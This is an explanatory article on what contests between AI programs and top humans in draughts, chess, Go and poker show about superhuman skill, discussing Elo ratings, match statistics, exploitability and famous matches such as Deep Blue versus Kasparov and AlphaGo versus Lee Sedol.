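# Contests between AI and top humans as evidence of superhuman skill

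## What a contest against top humans is meant to show

Contests between AI systems and top human competitors publicly test machine skill by having both sides attempt the same task under agreed rules. Since the 1990s, developers have staged them in draughts, chess, Go, poker and Diplomacy (a board game of alliances and negotiation), and later in olympiad mathematics and competitive programming. IBM's Deep Blue in chess and DeepMind's AlphaGo in Go are the most famous winners. After such a win, journalists and researchers often call the system superhuman.

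The more common way to compare machines with people is by their average scores on a set of test questions. Contests have two advantages over such tests. First, they can use human players known to be among the best. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that the "human level" on a test depends on who took it, and that researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. In chess and Go, decades of competition have ranked a very large number of players, so the best are roughly known. Second, the rules settle the result. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) contrasts Go, where the rules designate a winner, with reading mammograms, where experts must first work out the right answers. Language tests of a few years ago had neither advantage. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance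 in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists faults in their data and scoring, and concludes that nobody then had good evidence for calling language models superhuman on them, or for calling people better.

### Four claims behind one word

Even with a champion on the other side of the board, "superhuman" is a loose word. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* notes that it could mean better than the average person, than the average expert, than any human, or than humanity's collective ability. Those readings differ over who the humans are. Contests add a further uncertainty: how dependably the machine wins, and what the humans may try against it. Four claims come up again and again:

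1. The system beat the best human once.
2. It would beat the best human most of the time.
3. No human can beat it by any strategy.
4. It beats many experts working together.

An invented game called Sheet shows how much they differ. Two players race to answer a hundred multiplication problems posted on a wall and numbered 1 to 100. The first player to write the correct answer to a problem claims it, and the player with more claims at the end wins. The best human needs six seconds per problem.

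Suppose a program needs eight seconds on most days, but on one day in ten its computer runs well and it needs only five. If it plays the champion on one of those days and wins 55 to 45, it has beaten the best human even though it would lose nine rematches in ten.

Its successor takes four seconds per problem every day. It starts from problem 1 while the champion starts from problem 100, and it wins 60 to 40 every time. But it always works down the sheet in order, and it checks whether a problem has been claimed only after solving it. An amateur who needs seven seconds per problem, and who loses to the champion, can exploit this. The amateur answers problems just ahead of the program, so that the program keeps spending four seconds on problems it can no longer claim. In the 400 seconds the program needs to get down the sheet, the amateur wins 57 to 43, even though the program reliably beats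 the champion.

The developers then repair the program so that it skips claimed problems and picks its next one at random, and players can no longer deliberately get to that problem first. A lone human claims at most one problem every six seconds, while the program claims about one every four, and no strategy changes these rates much. A team of ten ordinary players, each needing eight seconds per problem, still beats the program by about 83 to 17.

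Strength in real games can't be measured directly, as speed can with a stopwatch, which makes it harder to distinguish a match win from a reliable edge, or a reliable edge from being unbeatable. A short match is weak evidence of a reliable edge. If two players are exactly equal and draws are impossible, each has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. No number of victories can prove that no human can beat a program, and one repeatable winning strategy refutes that claim. In most writing about games, "superhuman" means reliably better than the best human at a stated task under stated conditions.

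### A ladder of performance

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to standardize the vocabulary for describing AI capability. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks. Their scale puts tools without AI, such as calculators, at level 0 and ranks other systems by how many people they outperform. It has separate columns for narrow systems, which do a single kind of task, and general ones.

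| Level | Name | Standard | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5 | Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold |

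From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a chess program's wins against people who do not play chess do not count. The three examples at the top level are DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, a chess engine, and a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The ladder requires a superhuman system to outperform all humans, but it is much less clear about what counts as outperforming them. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both won matches against champions but sit one rung below the top, which suggests that a match victory is not enough. Stockfish's place on the top rung suggests that a large and lasting lead is enough. The definition does not specify whether a system on the top rung must also withstand every strategy a human might try. Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate and say that an unambiguous classification would need a standardised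 set of tasks.

A later proposal from Google DeepMind shows why the top level is hard to measure outside established games. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculating the percentage of the sample that each system beats. They note that matching the best person in the sample would be a stronger test than reaching the 99th percentile, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The best of a thousand volunteers may also be far worse than the best person alive. In games that have a world championship, a match against the champion avoids much of this problem.

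Comparing AI with a group of people sets an even higher bar, which researchers define in different ways. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how work on predicting future events defines "superforecaster-level" by the pooled predictions of several experts; one such comparison used about ten forecasters and a hundred questions. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing AI experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task. At least two experts try every task, with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI system. Different experts may do best on different tasks, so the combined bar can be higher than any one of them could reach, though it is still set by only a few people.

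The most demanding version comes from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that outdo large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. Its example is tens of thousands of experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The date matters because a group with later technology could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. The paper also credits the group with whatever its best member could do alone, so a system that beats the group has also beaten every individual, including the amateur with the trick in Sheet, which a system that only outscores the average of ten experts has not done.

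### Ratings and the single scale

For the claim of a reliable edge there is a standard measure. The Elo rating takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master whose system the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Each player has a number, and the difference *d* between two players' numbers predicts the stronger one's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player with a lead of 200 rating points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. Over a hundred games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 10/11, about 0.91. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results, so an upset changes them a lot and a routine win changes them little.

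Only differences between ratings affect predictions, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating changes none of them. Ratings from two groups of players who never meet can't be compared. This is a problem for game programs, which mostly play other programs. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) avoids it by setting the rating of perfect play at zero on small boards, where an existing program already plays perfectly. Full-size chess and Go have no known perfect player to serve as this reference point.

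The formula also assumes that strength is a single scale, so if the program beats the champion and the champion beats the amateur, the program must beat the amateur by an even wider margin. In Sheet, before the repair, the amateur usually beats the program. Suppose for illustration that each favourite in that circle wins ten games in eleven, which corresponds to a gap of 400 points. If the amateur plays only the champion, the ratings settle at 800 for the program, 400 for the champion and 0 for the amateur. The formula then predicts that the program will beat the amateur 99 times in 100, but it actually loses ten games in eleven. If the amateur plays only the program, the amateur is rated 800 and the champion 0. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the true odds do not fit a single scale, at least two ways of pairing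 the players lead to different final ratings.

The Elo formula can mislead even when there is no circle of players who each beat the next. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives examples with three players and a clear ranking. If A beats B in 10 of 11 games and B beats C at the same rate, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 100 of 101 games, but the actual rate may differ.

How much this matters depends on how common circles are among strong players. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), earlier work pictured many real games as a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of circles at that skill level. The top is widest in the middle and narrowest at the tip, so a single scale should work well among the very best players. That would support comparing programs with champions, but Go has since provided an exception. In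 *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, a Go program stronger than human professionals.

### Average-case and worst-case strength

Average-case strength is how well a system does against the opponents or problems it normally meets, and worst-case strength is how well it does against an opponent who has searched for its weaknesses. A rating from ordinary games measures only average-case strength. The unrepaired program in Sheet has an average-case result of 60 to 40 against the champion, but a worst-case result no better than 43 to 57.

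People have weaknesses too, and professionals prepare for particular opponents. But a person who loses to a trick will usually look out for it next time, while a program that stays the same between games can lose to it indefinitely. Wang and colleagues study this situation, in which a fixed program faces an opponent free to practise against it.

Exploitability, the precise measure of worst-case strength, is how much a strategy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. Researchers can compute it exactly for some small games. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so researchers can only search for an opponent that beats the strategy, and the strategy's average loss to that opponent is a lower bound on its exploitability. Wang and colleagues observe that some weakness must exist because perfect play in so complex a game is out of reach.

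It is therefore more useful to ask how hard a weakness is to find and who can exploit it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest three tests. The program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an opponent to beat it should take a great deal of computing, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by computing more during play. The claim that no human can beat the program fails if a person can learn to exploit a weakness, but not if only another computer can.

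### Kinds of contest

The simplest design is the champion match, in which one program plays one leading player for a set number of games under the same rules and time limits. Games of chance need longer matches because even the better poker player loses many hands. Poker organisers fix the stakes and the opponents and run thousands of hands, sometimes dealing the same cards twice with the sides swapped, so that most of the luck cancels out.

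In an anonymous league, the program plays many people instead of a single champion. It joins under an ordinary account name, so its opponents do not know that one of the players is a machine and do not prepare for it. The rules and scoring stay fixed while the opponents change from game to game, so the result reflects average-case strength against the whole field.

In a written examination, people and machines answer the same questions instead of playing against each other. Markers apply the same scheme to both, and the comparison is between their scores. How far the result can be trusted depends partly on whether the contest's own judges marked the answers or the developer arranged the marking. In a live judged contest, the system receives new problems at the same time as the human entrants and submits its answers to the same judge by the same deadline, so it cannot have seen the solutions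 in training. Such a contest does not necessarily limit test-time compute, the computing that the developer uses while the system answers.

Once one side always wins, more matches on equal terms can't show how large the gap is. A handicap match gives the weaker side extra stones in Go, or removes one of the stronger side's pieces in chess. The handicap needed to even out the results measures the difference in strength. Organisers can also restrict the machine, for instance by slowing it to roughly human speed, to find out how much of its lead comes from better decisions.

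A search for weaknesses keeps the program fixed and varies the opponent, the reverse of a champion match. Researchers look for a winning trick by hand or train a second program, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat the first. The second program may play very badly against everyone else. This is the only one of these designs that tests worst-case strength directly. If the search succeeds, the winning games prove that this version of the program has a weakness. If it fails, researchers can conclude only that they did not find one with the time and computing power they had.

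## Matches against a champion in draughts, chess and Go

Programs overtook the best human players first in draughts, then chess, then Go. People remember one or two matches against a champion in each, but those matches were short and their conditions differed widely. None of the three games involves luck or hidden information, so skill decides the result. The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of games played.

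### Draughts: Chinook against Marion Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work in 1989 on Chinook, a program for 8×8 draughts, which North Americans call checkers. The player they had to beat was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor. *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996) counts seven losses in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook.

Chinook came second to Tinsley in the 1990 US championship, which entitled it to challenge him for the world title. The American and English federations refused to sanction a title match with a computer. Tinsley, who had grown bored with human opponents, resigned his title and signed a contract to play anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship. In the best-of-40 match, held in London in August 1992, Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33 (Schaeffer, Treloar and colleagues,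 1993).

The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. Silicon Graphics (1994), the sponsor, had announced thirty games, but after six draws Tinsley withdrew because of ill health, and the title passed to Chinook by forfeit. Doctors diagnosed his cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995. The six draws are weak evidence of who was stronger, because about 85% of the 1992 games were draws, and at that rate two players will draw six in a row 37% of the time, even if one is slightly better.

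Chinook's other results are better evidence of its skill. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and 44 against commercial programs, and it lost one. In January 1995 it beat Don Lafferty, whom its developers considered the second-best human player, by one win to none with 31 draws. By then it was probably the strongest active player in the world, but nobody can say whether it was stronger than Tinsley.

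Schaeffer's group avoided the question by solving the game itself. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the researchers worked from both ends of the game. They first determined the outcome of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, a total of 39 trillion positions. Then they searched forward from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached a position in this database. Players must capture whenever they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and the search reaches the database sooner.

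The forward search could ignore most of the game, because proving a draw takes much less work than a full analysis. Black moves first and has seven opening moves. To show that Black can at least draw, the researchers needed only one opening move that avoids a loss against all seven of White's replies. To show that Black can do no better, they needed only one White reply per opening move that prevents a Black win. Analysing 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings was enough.

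The resulting program cannot lose from the standard starting position with either colour. Its exploitability is zero, and it is the only program in these three games that has been proved unbeatable by any human strategy. Schaeffer's group argued that because Tinsley occasionally made losing mistakes and a perfect player never does, computers must now be better than any fallible human. That is a fair conclusion about the 2007 program, but it does not settle who would have won in Boston. The proof applies to the standard starting position, whereas tournament games begin with three randomly chosen moves. A program that never loses may also still draw every game against a careful opponent.

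### Chess: Deep Blue and its successors

IBM's Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated the legal moves, the replies to them and so on, scored the position at the end of each line, and picked the move that secured the best score whatever the opponent did. Special-purpose chips did most of this work. They scored a position by adding up values for about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or a king without shelter. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the more familiar figure of 200 million, which is close to the speed the machine reached in quiet positions. In three minutes it covered every sequence of about twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines much further.

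An earlier version of Deep Blue, with 216 chips, played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied its play, found weaknesses and won three of the remaining five games, taking the match 4–2. IBM's team more than doubled the number of chips, redesigned the scoring and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on the machine's chess knowledge. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), most experts still expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch.

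The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game. In the second game, Deep Blue outplayed him, and he resigned in a position that other players soon showed he could have drawn. Three draws followed. In the sixth game, Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, in less than an hour. Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5.

The second game started an argument that lasted for years. Deep Blue found a subtle bishop move that Kasparov thought only the world's best players could find, yet at the end it missed a draw that he considered simple. He suggested that people might have been choosing some of its moves. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute both to the machine's search. They say it spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three because deeper search had revealed a problem with the move it first preferred,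 and it missed the draw because the drawing line was a few moves deeper than it could search.

Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's calculations but did not get them during the match. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) reported that the team's leader, C. J. Tan, promised to publish the logs. The logs later came out, and *Komodo 8* (Albert Silver, 2015) compared them with a modern chess engine's analysis and found a win that Kasparov had missed. Kasparov has since dropped the accusation of cheating. *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017), a review of his book *Deep Thinking*, quotes him as saying that after twenty years his answer to whether Deep Blue cheated is now "no".

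His complaint that the opponent kept changing is stronger. Campbell and colleagues write that before each game the team chose the machine's openings to suit the state of the match, and that it made last-minute corrections in a small "override" book. Kasparov wrote in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* that the team also claimed it could alter the machine's style and judgement between games. Human players prepare between games too, often with assistants. But Kasparov had won in 1996 by finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly, which works badly against a machine that engineers can adjust overnight.

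Kasparov asked for a rematch of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser and logs of ten earlier games provided in advance. IBM declined. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) reported that the company had moved Deep Blue to analysing data on finance, investment and medicine. The full 1997 version never played another public match.

Later matches used programs that ran on ordinary computers. Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002. Kasparov tied two matches against commercial programs in 2003, as he recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5.5 to 0.5. In Bonn in late 2006, Kramnik, then world champion, lost a rematch to Deep Fritz 4–2, losing two games and drawing four.

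The conditions in Bonn addressed several of the complaints about the 1997 match. Kramnik received a copy of the program weeks in advance, and the only changes allowed during the match were limited updates to its opening book. Deep Fritz examined about eight million positions per second, roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's speed, so better software had made up for much less powerful hardware. However, Kramnik lost the second game by overlooking a checkmate in one move.

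### Go: AlphaGo

Deep Blue's method did not carry over to Go. A player usually has far more legal moves than in chess, and there is no simple way to score a position, since the stones are identical and the worth of each depends on its surroundings. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo dealt with both problems. Policy networks, trained first on games between strong human players, picked out promising moves so the search could concentrate on a few of them. Value networks estimated which side was winning.

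AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in private in October 2015. It won all five formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal ones. Fan was a professional but well below the world's best. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. Before their match in Seoul in March 2016, he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match.

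Lee was behind in the fourth game when he played move 78, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, and it replied with a mistake. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, the program's estimate of its own winning chances was still about 70% at that point and collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played several plainly bad moves and resigned. Its design helps to explain the loss, because its search concentrates on moves its network rates as likely and spends little time on a strong move rated very unlikely. Lee lost the fifth game.

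Around New Year 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo joined two online Go servers under the names Magister and Master. It played fast games against many of the strongest professionals, including Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and won all sixty. DeepMind did not say the accounts belonged to AlphaGo until the series was ending. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, AlphaGo beat Ke in all three games of a formal match. At the same event it beat five Chinese professionals who chose their moves together. This was a rare test of a program against several experts at once, though it was a single game. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition.

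| Opponent | Date | Thinking time | AlphaGo's result | Chance that an equal player would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, formal games | October 2015 | 1 hour each, then overtime | 5–0 | 3% |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 2 hours each, then overtime | 4–1 | 19% |
| Professionals online | December 2016 to January 2017 | mostly 30 seconds a move | 60–0 | about 1 in 10^18 |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3 hours each, then overtime | 3–0 | 13% |

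### How much a short match can prove

Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of 6 in 1997, or 58%. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating lead that would predict such a score:

lead = 400 × log10(0.583 / 0.417) ≈ 58 points

The uncertainty is much larger than the lead. Deep Blue's results, in order, were 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely single results scatter around the average, is 0.38. Dividing that by the square root of six gives an uncertainty of 0.15 in the average score. A 95% range extends about twice as far on each side, from 0.28 to 0.88, or very roughly −160 to +350 in rating points. At the low end Kasparov would be a clear favourite in a rematch, and at the high end he would score about one point in eight games. This method understates the uncertainty when there are so few games, and the usual correction for small samples widens the range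 to about −250 to +660.

The calculation also treats the six games as separate trials between two players of fixed strength. But the machine changed during the match, and Kasparov wrote that the second game upset his concentration in all the later games.

A few more games would not have made it much clearer which player was stronger. If Deep Blue had kept winning a third of its games, drawing half and losing a sixth, it would have needed about seventy games before the 95% range excluded equal strength. The ten-game rematch Kasparov proposed could have shown a large difference, but if it had ended level, either player could still have been up to about 160 rating points stronger.

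The same method gives Deep Fritz a lead of 120 points over Kramnik in 2006, with a range of about −30 to +335, so that match also does not quite rule out equal strength. The 1992 draughts match is more informative than either. Tinsley scored 20.5 out of 39 against Chinook, which implies a lead of 18 points. Because so many games were draws, the range is only −25 to +60, so the two were close to equal that year.

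Go has almost no draws, so it is simpler to ask how often an equal player would do as well as AlphaGo did. The table shows that neither the match against Lee nor the one against Ke is strong evidence by itself, but the sixty online wins are. A player who wins 95% of games will win sixty in a row only about one time in twenty, so AlphaGo's true winning rate was very probably higher than that, which means a lead of more than 500 points over its typical opponent. The games were fast, which probably favoured the program, and few of its opponents had any chance to prepare for it, so the wins show a very large lead in average-case strength under those conditions.

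### Weaknesses of the champion match

The humans in these matches usually knew too little about their opponent, sometimes because the developers intended it, and playing more games would not have fixed this. Before the 1994 draughts match against Tinsley, Chinook beat Derek Oldbury, the official world champion, by three wins to none with nine draws, and both sides agreed to keep the games secret. The Chinook team also switched off its prepared opening surprises in public tournaments, then slightly altered the program's style before the match, so much of what Tinsley had learned about it was out of date.

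Lee Sedol could study AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, and his confidence was reasonable given what he had seen. But the program gained about 600 points between the two matches, according to DeepMind's own ratings. AlphaGo's developers could study games from Lee's whole career, although they did not train the program specifically on his games.

A champion is only one opponent, and a program's style may suit play against that one in particular. Schaeffer and Plaat thought in 1997 that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances. They also thought Deep Blue had not shown that it could beat the other leading grandmasters, and suggested that Anatoly Karpov's positional style might have troubled it. Weber quotes the former US champion Lev Alburt as saying that a hundred grandmasters could beat the machine. Nobody could test these opinions after IBM retired Deep Blue.

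A person's form on the day also matters more in a short match. Kasparov had prepared for the 1997 match by planning slow, unfamiliar openings that were supposed to confuse computers, and both his losses came in lines he seldom played. His blunder in the sixth game is poor evidence of the two sides' relative strength. Such failures are part of human play, and a program that never tires has a real advantage, but we can learn little from six games about how often a champion blunders like this.

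IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor that paid the officials, which made matters worse. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, and pointed out that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. But the arrangement meant that IBM alone could decide whether the machine ever played again.

### Why later programs settled the question

Within a few years none of this mattered much in chess, because programs kept improving and anyone could buy one. Kasparov wrote that by 2010 a $50 home computer program would crush most grandmasters. He still thought he would have had good chances in a 1998 rematch, but accepted that computers were always going to overtake people. Today the best engines are rated above 3,600 on lists made from games between programs, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. If the two scales matched, such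 an engine would score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. The scales do not match exactly, because engines now rarely play people on even terms, but the gap is far too large for that mismatch to explain.

Such a lead answers the objections to the famous matches better than any analysis of those matches could, because it does not depend on six games or one man's mood, and players can study the program for as long as they like before they face it. It does not show whether Deep Blue was better than Kasparov in May 1997. The evidence on that question is still Deep Blue's score of 3.5 points out of 6 and what modern engines find when they analyse the games.

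In 2017, the year after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, and 89 to 11 against the version that had won sixty online games against top professionals. Strong Go programs later became free to download, and professionals now train with them every day.

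These results leave no reasonable doubt that the best programs are stronger than the best people in normal even games. But AlphaGo Zero's margins come from games against other programs, and KataGo's losses show that such margins do not always hold against a new kind of opponent.

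## Poker: long matches, luck and exploitability

In poker, unlike draughts, chess and Go, luck decides most single hands, so a short match gives almost no evidence of who is better. Researchers have therefore run matches of tens of thousands of hands and found ways to correct the results for luck. For one form of poker, they also calculated exactly how much a program would lose to an opponent that exploited its weaknesses perfectly, which nobody can do for full-size chess or Go.

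Most of this work concerns two-player Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player must put a fixed stake, the big blind, into the pot, and the other must put in half as much. Each player then gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each stage, and a player who will not match a bet folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. Limit poker fixes the size of every bet, while no-limit poker lets players bet all their chips. In the main two-player research matches, which were no-limit, each player started every hand with 200 big blinds.

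The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit researchers use for winnings. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on average, because they alternate between posting the big blind (1,000) and the small blind (500). *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals regard 50 as a sizable margin.

### How many hands it takes

The result of one hand of two-player no-limit poker has a standard deviation of about 20 big blinds, though the published margins of error imply about 24 in one of the matches below and about 14 in another. An edge of 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand is 400 times smaller. Expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of hands, while their standard deviation grows only with the square root, so the two are equal after 400², or 160,000, hands.

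| Hands | Big blinds won through an edge of 50 | Typical swing from luck, in big blinds | Rough chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 200 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 60% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 84% |
| 640,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 98% |

The edge becomes twice as large as the typical swing, which is roughly the usual standard of proof, only after 640,000 hands. A person playing 200 hands an hour for twelve hours a day would need almost nine months to play that many. Larger edges take far fewer hands to detect, because the number required falls with the square of the edge. An edge of 150 needs about 70,000 hands and an edge of 500 needs about 6,400. A match of practical length can therefore show that one side is much better, but it cannot separate two players of nearly equal skill.

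### Subtracting the luck

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal the same cards twice with the sides swapped. In an example from Ganzfried (2015), *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, a human with a pair of aces wins $5,000 from a program with a pair of kings, which looks like good play by the human. But a second human, who holds the kings against the program's aces, loses $10,000. Together, the two hands suggest that the program played better.

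Duplicate deals remove less noise than one might expect, because the betting rarely goes the same way twice. Lisý and Bowling (2016) combined them with another noise-reducing technique in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, and their margins of error shrank by only about 20%, roughly the same reduction as playing 50% more hands.

Neil Burch and colleagues developed a more powerful correction, AIVAT, which requires a rough estimate of how much each hand is worth in each situation. Suppose the program's position is worth 2 big blinds on average over all the cards that might come next, and the card that does come raises it to 12. The extra 10 is luck, so AIVAT subtracts it from the program's result. If the card had lowered the value to −3, AIVAT would have added 5. These corrections average zero over all possible cards, so they cannot favour either side however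 crude the estimates are, though worse estimates leave more noise in the result.

AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. Because the opponent cannot see the program's cards and would have acted the same whatever they were, AIVAT can also average the result over all the hands with which the program might have bet the same way. None of this works for a human player's choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

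In tests reported in *AIVAT* (2016), the technique cut the standard deviation to a third, so a tenth as many hands gave the same certainty. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar cut of 68% over a million hands that a program played against itself. Reductions like these decide whether a test against professionals is practical. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the example of the program Libratus, which four professionals played from morning to evening for 20 days.

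### Matches against professionals

Between 2015 and 2019, three research programs played professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, and a fourth played them at six-player tables. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the one for Libratus is calculated from the published significance level.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 specialists | 80,000 | −92 | just includes zero |
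| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +486 | 446 to 526 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | +147 | about 70 to 225 |
| Pluribus, 2019, one copy at the table | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | +48 | −1 to 97 |
| Pluribus, 2019, five copies at the table | 1 professional at a time | 10,000 | +32 | 3 to 61 |

Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Claudico, which played Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les in a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. All four ranked among the world's top ten at two-player no-limit. Together they finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 7,327 big blinds according to The Robot Report, and three of the four beat the program.

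The university's press release, Spice and Watts (2015), *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, nevertheless described the result as a "statistical tie" and quoted Sandholm calling such a tie "a tremendous achievement". Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans" and reported that the margin was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

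Both descriptions rest on the same numbers, but "tie" is misleading, because failing to rule out equal skill doesn't show that the two sides were equally skilled. A human lead of 183, twice what the players achieved, fits the data as well as a lead of zero. An equally skilled program would have done this badly less than one time in ten. By the same standard, AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol would also be a tie, since an equal player would win at least four of five games 19% of the time.

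The way the professionals won also counts against the word. No-limit poker allows far too many bet sizes for a program to plan for each one, so Claudico's developers had it compute a strategy for a simplified game with a few sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random. If the bet is a fraction *x* of the pot and the nearest sizes are *A* and *B*, the chance of choosing the smaller size, *A*, was

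(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

Suppose a player bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest sizes are no bet and a quarter of the pot. Then *x* is 0.2, *A* is 0 and *B* is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.05/0.3, so Claudico would treat one in six such bets, on average, as no bet. It would then have the wrong pot size until the final round of betting, when it calculated a new strategy from the true amount. In one hand it folded after putting in nearly 10,000 chips because it was following a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. It needed only a 25% chance of winning to justify calling, and it had 33% against its opponent's cards. Ganzfried notes that such errors are rare but become costly when opponents deliberately cause them. Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness.

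**DeepStack**, a program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, avoided the problem by recalculating its strategy at each decision from the actual pot and bets. It looked a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth beyond that point. In November and December 2016 it played online against 33 professionals from 17 countries. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands, and 11 did.

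AIVAT made these short matches informative. It changed DeepStack's overall result from 492 ± 220 to 486 ± 40, a precision that would have taken about thirty times as many hands to reach from chip counts alone. The correction mattered even more for individual results. Martin Sturc, the best of the finishers, won 515 a hand from DeepStack in chips, but after correction he was losing 70 ± 119. DeepStack beat the other ten finishers by statistically significant margins.

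So DeepStack was certainly much better than these players, and on this evidence it was stronger than many professionals, but nobody had tested it against the strongest. The players described themselves as professionals when they registered, and only the top three won prizes. Two of the 11 who finished lost about 1,000 a hand, significantly more than they would have lost by folding every time. Libratus's developers, who were rivals, point out that the players did not specialise in the two-player game.

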